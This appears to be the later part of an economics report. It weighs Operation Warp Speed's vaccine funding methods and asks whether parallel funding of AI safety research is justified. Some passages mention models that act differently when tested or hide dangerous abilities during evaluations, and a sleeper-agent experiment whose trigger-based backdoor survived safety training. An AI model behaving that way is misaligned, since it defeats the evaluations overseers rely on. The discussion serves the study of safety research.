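The $390 billion estimate is based on an assumption, not a measurement, that early investment brought vaccination forward by three months. It equals three months of the pandemic's estimated harm in the United States, at about $130 billion a month. Had early investment saved only one month, the estimated benefit would have been about $130 billion.

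A three-month gain is plausible for a company that would otherwise have waited to manufacture at scale. Castillo and colleagues put the usual delay between approval and large-scale vaccination at six months or more, and Moderna was manufacturing at scale almost four months before its authorization. But the comparison assumes that every company, including Pfizer, would have waited, and Pfizer didn't wait.

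The $557 billion figure needs more caution because it depends on delivering about 40 million doses a week from January 2021, while actual supply reached only 24 million a week in March. Clinics would also have had to give the extra doses as fast as factories made them, and enough people would have had to want them. On the other hand, the figure could be too low because the authors assumed that treatments and other measures would halve the harm by the time vaccines arrived, which they later called too optimistic.

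D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccination prevented 235,000 US deaths in its first ten months, which they value at $2.7 trillion. That is strong evidence that the vaccines were worth buying, but it does not show how much later they would have arrived without early funding. Tabarrok made his assumption about the effect of early funding explicit in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply*. He wrote that advance commitments were worth $2.4 trillion if they had raised world capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses.

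### Paying for attempts or paying for success

A government that wants factories built early can pay firms whether or not they succeed (push funding, as with Moderna) or only if they succeed (pull funding, as with Pfizer). Ahuja and colleagues compare the two using an example in which two firms can each build a factory for $4 per unit of capacity. One firm has a 20% chance of success and the other has a 5% chance.

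With push funding, the government pays each of the two firms $4 per dose of capacity. For 100 million doses of capacity at each firm, the total is $0.8 billion.

With pull funding, the first firm needs a price of $20 a dose to break even, since a 20% chance of $20 is worth $4. The second needs $80. If the government knew each firm's chances, it could offer them different prices, and the expected cost would again be $0.8 billion. But firms know their own prospects better than the government does. If the government has to offer everyone the same price, it must offer $80 to attract the second firm. The expected cost is then $2 billion: $1.6 billion for the first firm and $0.4 billion for the second. The extra $1.2 billion is profit for the first firm, which would have taken part at $20 a dose.

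Push funding is therefore cheaper when a government wants to include vaccines that are unlikely to succeed and can check what a factory costs. But a firm with all its costs covered has little reason to control them or to abandon a hopeless project. Push funding can also attract firms with no realistic chance of success. The contract with Emergent shows the risk of paying up front: the government paid for capacity, and most of what the plant made was unusable. Pull funding puts these risks on the firm, and it can attract good candidates that officials have never heard of.

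Ahuja and colleagues proposed a mixture in which the government would pay 85% of the cost of capacity up front and a bonus for doses delivered soon after approval. The firm would lose its 15% if the vaccine failed. In the five-candidate example from Athey and colleagues, the bonus has to be $33 a course to attract the least promising firm. Giving firms this stake in the result raises the total cost by a fairly small amount, from $50 billion with push funding alone to $53.2 billion.

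The group also advised governments to buy production capacity rather than a set number of doses. A customer who orders doses may have to wait while a small factory fills other customers' orders. The European Union had this problem with AstraZeneca, which delivered only a third of 300 million contracted doses on time. Paying for a new production line speeds up delivery, and other countries can use the line afterwards.

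Moderna's contracts came fairly close to the proposed mixture. But their bonus depended on the date of authorization, so it gave the company no extra reason to deliver quickly once the vaccine was authorized.

### Why not an advance market commitment?

Kremer had long been associated with a form of pull funding called the advance market commitment (AMC), a promise to buy a total quantity from any firm whose product qualifies. He and Rachel Glennerster proposed it in 2004. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) describes the first AMC, in which donors paid a premium on the first doses sold to developing countries and manufacturers agreed in return to keep supplying the vaccine at lower prices.

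Donors committed $1.5 billion to this pilot. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that firms developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those children might have been vaccinated without the commitment. Reviewers for *Unjournal Evals* also called for further checks on the paper's estimates.

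Ahuja and colleagues argue that the classic AMC suits difficult research on a limited budget, where a funder can judge neither what the work should cost nor who is likely to succeed. Paying only for results then attracts firms that think they are likely to succeed and deters the others. In the pandemic, however, governments also wanted the less likely candidates, and factory costs were easier to check than research costs. Countries competing for scarce doses could also have lured suppliers away from a shared commitment by offering slightly more.

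Pull funding requires the buyer to define success in advance. D'Souza and colleagues note that this was possible for Covid-19 vaccines because the disease was known and the FDA had standards for safety and efficacy. Defining success is much harder when the basic science is unsettled.

### Would Pfizer have been enough?

Pfizer bore its own risk, so it is the best available test of what companies would have done without early public money. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called Pfizer's vaccine the "real-world market counterfactual" to the programme. Scott Lincicome and Huan Zhu argued similarly in a paper quoted in Conversable Economist's *Was Vaccine Development an Example of Successful Industrial Policy* (2021), noting that Pfizer and BioNTech began working together on the vaccine before the programme existed and that in April 2020 managers already expected to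 distribute doses late that year.

The programme may not deserve credit for the whole $390 billion. Pfizer supplied about half of the doses distributed in March 2021. If it would have supplied just as many without the programme, the programme's share of the benefit falls below half, because the earliest doses do the most good. That smaller share would still be several times what the government spent.

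Pfizer's investment was not entirely independent of governments, either. The US government had placed an advance order, though Cato doubts it made much difference. Ahuja and colleagues think advance orders mattered mainly because they reduced uncertainty. In earlier outbreaks, governments had promised money and then lost interest, leaving companies to cover the costs. BioNTech received a total of €475 million from the German grant and the European Union, according to *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown 2022).

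The argument's bigger weakness is that nobody knew in mid-2020 that Pfizer's vaccine would work. Ahuja and colleagues gave the leading mRNA candidates a 21.6% chance. Not every company could do what Pfizer did, either. Moderna had never sold a product and had no commercial factories, yet it supplied about two-fifths of the doses distributed in March 2021. It might have raised the money privately, but probably not as quickly. Pfizer also built capacity early, but not enough to supply the world in 2021.

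Cato also argues that the programme slowed Pfizer down. The government gave the other five companies priority for scarce materials, and Slaoui said this left Pfizer "at the bottom of the queue". Bown's account supports part of this. Pfizer refused a contract with a priority rating in July 2020, ran short of supplies and asked for a rating in December. The shortage was partly a result of Pfizer's own choice, but the priority given to other companies also contributed.

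Paying only on delivery also left officials poorly informed. Michigan Public (2021) reported that seventeen days before Pfizer's first delivery deadline, programme officials did not know the company was going to miss it.

### Was the recommended portfolio too large?

Athey and colleagues accept that their advice may have been too expensive. They counted each dollar of public spending as costing only a dollar, although the taxes that fund it also distort the economy. They may also have been too pessimistic about the vaccines. Their model gave each of the programme's six vaccines at most a 29% chance of success, but all six had US or European authorization by the end of 2022.

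The forecasts look more accurate under the model's own definition of success, which includes reaching large-scale production quickly. The model's probabilities for six phase 3 candidates, two on each platform, imply an average of 1.6 successes, and only the two mRNA vaccines clearly reached that scale quickly for the United States.

More optimistic forecasts would have reduced the recommended spending without changing the basic advice. When Ahuja and colleagues halved the risk of failure specific to each candidate, the best US portfolio still had 25 candidates, and its cost fell from $55 billion to about $40 billion. Athey and colleagues add that if officials had known which vaccines would succeed, they should have bought more capacity for those.

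## Whether the same reasoning supports funding AI research in parallel

### Proposals for a Warp Speed for AI

The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye made the comparison directly in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). He wanted the government to set the goal of building an AI system that could do ten years of machine-learning research in one year. The government would also set tests for the system, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing power and guard against foreign spies. He was certain that this plan would produce such a system within a year.

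Laye's plan would speed up the development of more capable AI rather than make AI safer. It also leaves out the large contracts for rival candidates and the manufacturing before trial results, which were the most expensive parts of the vaccine programme.

Other writers prefer the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* applies the model to safety. The proposed project would bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols.

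The Manhattan Project began with a portfolio of five ways to produce bomb fuel, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production (Scherer 2011, *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*).

Some proposals for safety research borrow payment methods instead. Kraprayoon's 2025 memo, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, recommended fast federal grants for basic research and advance market commitments (AMCs) for work with clear technical milestones, such as secure computing clusters for training large models.

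None of these works breaks the vaccine economists' argument into steps and checks whether each holds for AI. The five-premise version tested below is a new reconstruction of that argument.

### Which research lacks private money

AI companies already gamble on more capable models without public help. They have a reason to take the risk because they can sell a better model if they build one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's accounts, which show $5.56 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of the company's computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, mostly research, model development, internal use and free users.

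Safety research is different because much of its benefit goes to people who never pay for it, including competitors. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix failures that customers notice, such as bad service from a chatbot, but to neglect expensive basic research into how models behave. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but it based the figure on best-effort labels for a single week.

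The two kinds of research overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both less harmful and more useful, and is now standard. The case for outside funding is strongest for safety work that does little to improve the product.

### Nelson's case for parallel research

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Nelson (1959) argued that the US Air Force should run several projects through the early, cheap stages of development and then choose among them before the expensive stage. Nelson published a journal version in 1961, and Scherer retells its main example, a new fighter aircraft.

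A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Flight tests then reveal whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. The Air Force finishes only one aircraft, and picks a good design if it has one. These assumptions give the following averages:

| Strategy | Development cost | Time | Total if each month also costs $1 million |
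|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Two prototypes are cheaper than one as well as faster, because the second often saves the Air Force from having to finish a poor design. If a month's delay costs $1 million, the best number of prototypes is three. Scherer added the last row, which covers building prototypes one after another, because Nelson had not considered it. That strategy has the lowest development cost, but it is the best choice overall only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

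Nelson thought parallel projects made most sense when the advance sought was large, when nobody knew which alternative was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. Much safety research fits that description. A small team can often test an idea for far less than it would cost to build it into the largest models. A funder could therefore back many ideas and take only a few further, whereas Operation Warp Speed paid for large-scale production of five vaccines before it could choose among them.

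Scherer adds that the case for parallel work is stronger when a second success has value of its own. After the first good vaccine, another was mainly a backup and extra supply, but developers can use several safety methods on the same AI system, so one may catch what another misses.

### The five premises

The argument for funding many lines of safety research at once, and for spending early on whatever they will need later, depends on five premises:

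1. An earlier answer is worth far more than the duplicated effort costs.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which approach will work, and the approaches are unlikely to fail together.
3. A trusted test shows which approach worked.
4. Funders can build some slow later step before they have the answer.
5. Someone will adopt the result.

### Premise 1: the value of an earlier answer

Economists estimated that delaying vaccines would cost the United States about $130 billion a month. Nobody has a comparable figure for delaying AI safety research. It would depend on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, how soon, and how far research can reduce the danger, and experts disagree about all of these.

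Gan's model shows how much timing could matter if the danger is large. In its main scenario, an AI company takes 18 months to go from automating coding to building systems that outperform top experts. The company uses 5% of its computing for safety, and there is a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI. Raising the safety share to a constant 14.8%, with the extra computing taken from customers, lowers that chance to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51%, with the same total loss of service to customers. Knowledge gained early helps more because it reduces every later danger. The percentages follow from assumptions about the danger and are not forecasts.

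However, waiting could be more efficient, because stronger models may do safety research faster and lessons from today's models may not apply to later ones. Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that waiting is worthwhile only when both are true. Even then, the protection lost in the meantime can outweigh the gain.

The case for waiting also loses one of its main reasons if today's models are already good enough to help. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution, a new alignment research organization, says that the best models can now make real progress on theory, though it has an interest in saying so.

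The first premise is therefore plausible, but only for someone who thinks there is a substantial risk of catastrophe within years rather than decades.

### Premise 2: uncertainty and shared failures

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, wrote *Frequently Asked Questions* for people who want to found safety organizations. It describes a field whose experts disagree on fundamental assumptions.

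It is less clear that the approaches would fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques for alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, with seven conditions that could defeat them. They give an example of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated. They tentatively conclude, based on reasoning about how each technique works rather than measurement, that the seven techniques share many weaknesses but also differ in notable ways.

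Part of the overlap comes from shared methods. RLHF and several of the other techniques are additions to the usual way of training large language models. Some may work only up to a certain level of capability, so a sudden jump could cause several to fail at once. Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals, is an exception because it would need a different kind of training. Outside researchers also depend on a few companies for access to the most advanced models.

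People and funders overlap too. Bengio advises the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that has awarded a grant to LawZero, the non-profit he founded. Another adviser, Buck Shlegeris, heads Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. According to AISI, the project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. One mistaken belief could affect many of these grants, much as one factory's failures affected two vaccines, though the overlap doesn't show that the grants were poor choices.

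Philanthropic money may soon depend more on AI companies. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, discusses a projection that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI share prices would then cut the budget for scrutinizing AI. TNW adds that the need for scrutiny would grow at the same time. That is less convincing, because a crash would probably also slow AI development.

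A funder can reduce these correlations by choosing approaches that differ, as the vaccine programme did with platforms. Dung and Mai say funders should often prefer a less reliable technique if it has different weaknesses. This is difficult in practice. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research, *Request for Proposals*, covered 21 areas but was, by its own account, biased towards those its evaluators knew. It set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence and for more transparent model designs, though these are probably among the bets least likely to fail along with the rest.

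### Premise 3: a trusted test

The weakest premise is that results in AI safety can be measured as they are in a vaccine trial. A phase 3 trial counts infections in two groups, but the most important result in AI safety is a catastrophe that does not happen, which Coefficient Giving tells founders is "nearly impossible to measure". An AI model might also behave differently because it is being tested, which a vaccine cannot do. Open Philanthropy has requested research on whether models can hide dangerous abilities during evaluations.

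The lack of a test also limits pull funding. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize. A panel of experts could award a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", but Delaney thinks one big prize at the end would suit the field poorly because progress is likely to come in many small steps.

Prizes and AMCs look more promising for hardware that verifies how a data centre uses its chips. Delaney suggests an AMC for devices that would let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also recommends prize competitions for verification technology.

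Researchers can partly test an alignment method by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the method finds or removes it. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which a model misbehaved only when its instructions contained a particular trigger. Three standard safety techniques, used together, could fail to remove the behaviour. The trading firm Jane Street also helped run a $50,000 competition in which entrants had to find a hidden trigger.

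Such tests can expose a bad method, but passing them does not prove that a method will work on a much more capable model. They may still be adequate for Nelson's strategy, which only requires early tests to improve the choice of what to fund next, but they do not justify a huge early commitment to one method, the equivalent of ordering 100 million doses.

### Premise 4: building the slow step in advance

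Computing is the most obvious thing to reserve early. Gan uses a model to examine what a regulator loses by fixing the shares of computing for safety, capability research and customers before knowing how safety research works. The model covers 13 possibilities, which differ, for example, in how productive safety research is and how well its lessons carry over to stronger models. The regulator chooses the fixed shares that minimize the largest shortfall, across these possibilities, from what a fully informed regulator would have achieved.

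In the ten cases where safety work does not also advance capability, committing early raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with what an informed regulator would choose. When safety work does advance capability, the gap rises to as much as 5.9 points in the main version of the model. Safety work then causes less delay and lost service than the regulator expected, so an informed regulator would have done more of it.

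This favors early commitment, with two limits. The model sets how much computing goes to safety but not which ideas receive it, so it supports reserving general capacity more than betting on a particular method. A choice close to the best available can also still leave the risk very high. In one case where the danger continues after the 18 months, the chosen shares leave a 99% chance of catastrophe.

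Reserved computing capacity is also a safer purchase than vaccine doses. If a line of research fails, another project can use the same chips, much as any successful vaccine could use the government's glass vials.

But the research may be limited by talent rather than computing. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new safety organizations, names top talent as the bottleneck. If so, giving each researcher more chips would achieve little, and running many projects at once would leave each with fewer of the best people.

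This objection helps the case for spending early, because people and organizations take a long time to develop. Coefficient Giving argues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more than money in two years. Trained staff are probably the closest equivalent to a vaccine factory, and they can change projects more easily than most factories can change products. Some equipment also takes time to build. An Institute for Progress report by Fist and colleagues recommends shared hardware for testing verification technology and a fully verifiable data centre.

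### Premise 5: adoption

The government had agreed to buy the vaccines before they existed. A safety researcher usually has no such customer, and a few companies decide whether to use the result. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, which is often performance. The higher the tax, the more tempting it is for a company to go without the protection. Their extreme example is building only AI as weak as that of 2010, which would be safe but acceptable to few developers.

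Voluntary promises are only a partial solution. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord committing them to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors. Gan notes that the accord sets aside no computing power for safety research.

Still, companies do adopt some safety measures. RLHF spread partly because it was fairly cheap and improved the product. Anthropic says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up. Kraprayoon argues that companies need better security to sell to regulated industries, which gives them a reason to use some of the research.

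A funder could favour methods that are easy to adopt, but this conflicts with the second premise, because the easiest methods fit the usual way of training models and are more likely to share its weaknesses. A radically different design such as Scientist AI would diversify the portfolio, but it might not be adopted unless a regulator or a large customer demanded it.

### How funders spread their bets now

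Philanthropic and government funders already back many lines of safety research at once:

| Programme | Bets | Size | What further money depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | 60 projects | £50,000 to £1 million each | Reports on milestones |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | 21 research areas | About $40 million planned in total | – |
| Project Tailwind | New and growing organizations | $200,000 to $2 million at first, later up to $200 million or more | A new application, possibly within three months |
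| Resolution grant | One organization | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | Hiring success and computing needs |

The Alignment Project covers the widest range of disciplines of these. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes more than 800 applications, 101 shortlisted proposals and winners in fields from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. The £27 million fund averages about £450,000 a project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. This is still push funding, because the money covers costs and does not depend on a breakthrough.

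AISI first announced a second round of the project for the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Without a second stage, promising projects have to look elsewhere for the money to grow, and a funder loses much of the benefit of Nelson's strategy.

Project Tailwind comes closer to that strategy. Founders can start with a small grant for 9 to 18 months, test their idea and apply for more as soon as it shows promise.

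The Resolution grant is a more concentrated bet, at four times the planned budget of the whole 2025 call. Coefficient Giving approved it within six weeks of the first conversation. Resolution plans to work on several research areas, which adds some variety, but poor management could damage all of them. The $52 million of conditional money depends on whether Resolution can hire and use computing, not on whether its research is succeeding. That makes sense if nobody has a good early test, but it protects the funder less than Nelson's flight tests would. Resolution also promises to look for evidence of why alignment is hard, and a clear negative result would help other funders choose.

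Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Both amounts are small compared with the $18 billion or more spent on the vaccine programme. Even the larger one is less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter.

A funder that backs many approaches also has to be willing to change course. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), for example, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, was shifting from trying to explain neural networks fully to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Lindsey wrote that a full explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was proving workable. Anthropic already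 bases some of its monitoring on such tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The team made that decision without a trial result, by judging which work was making progress. It could move its people and much of their knowledge to the new goal, whereas a vaccine maker cannot reuse finished doses of a failed product. Redirecting research therefore wastes less than abandoning a vaccine, but without a clear test, a team can more easily continue a failing approach for too long or drop a slow one too soon.
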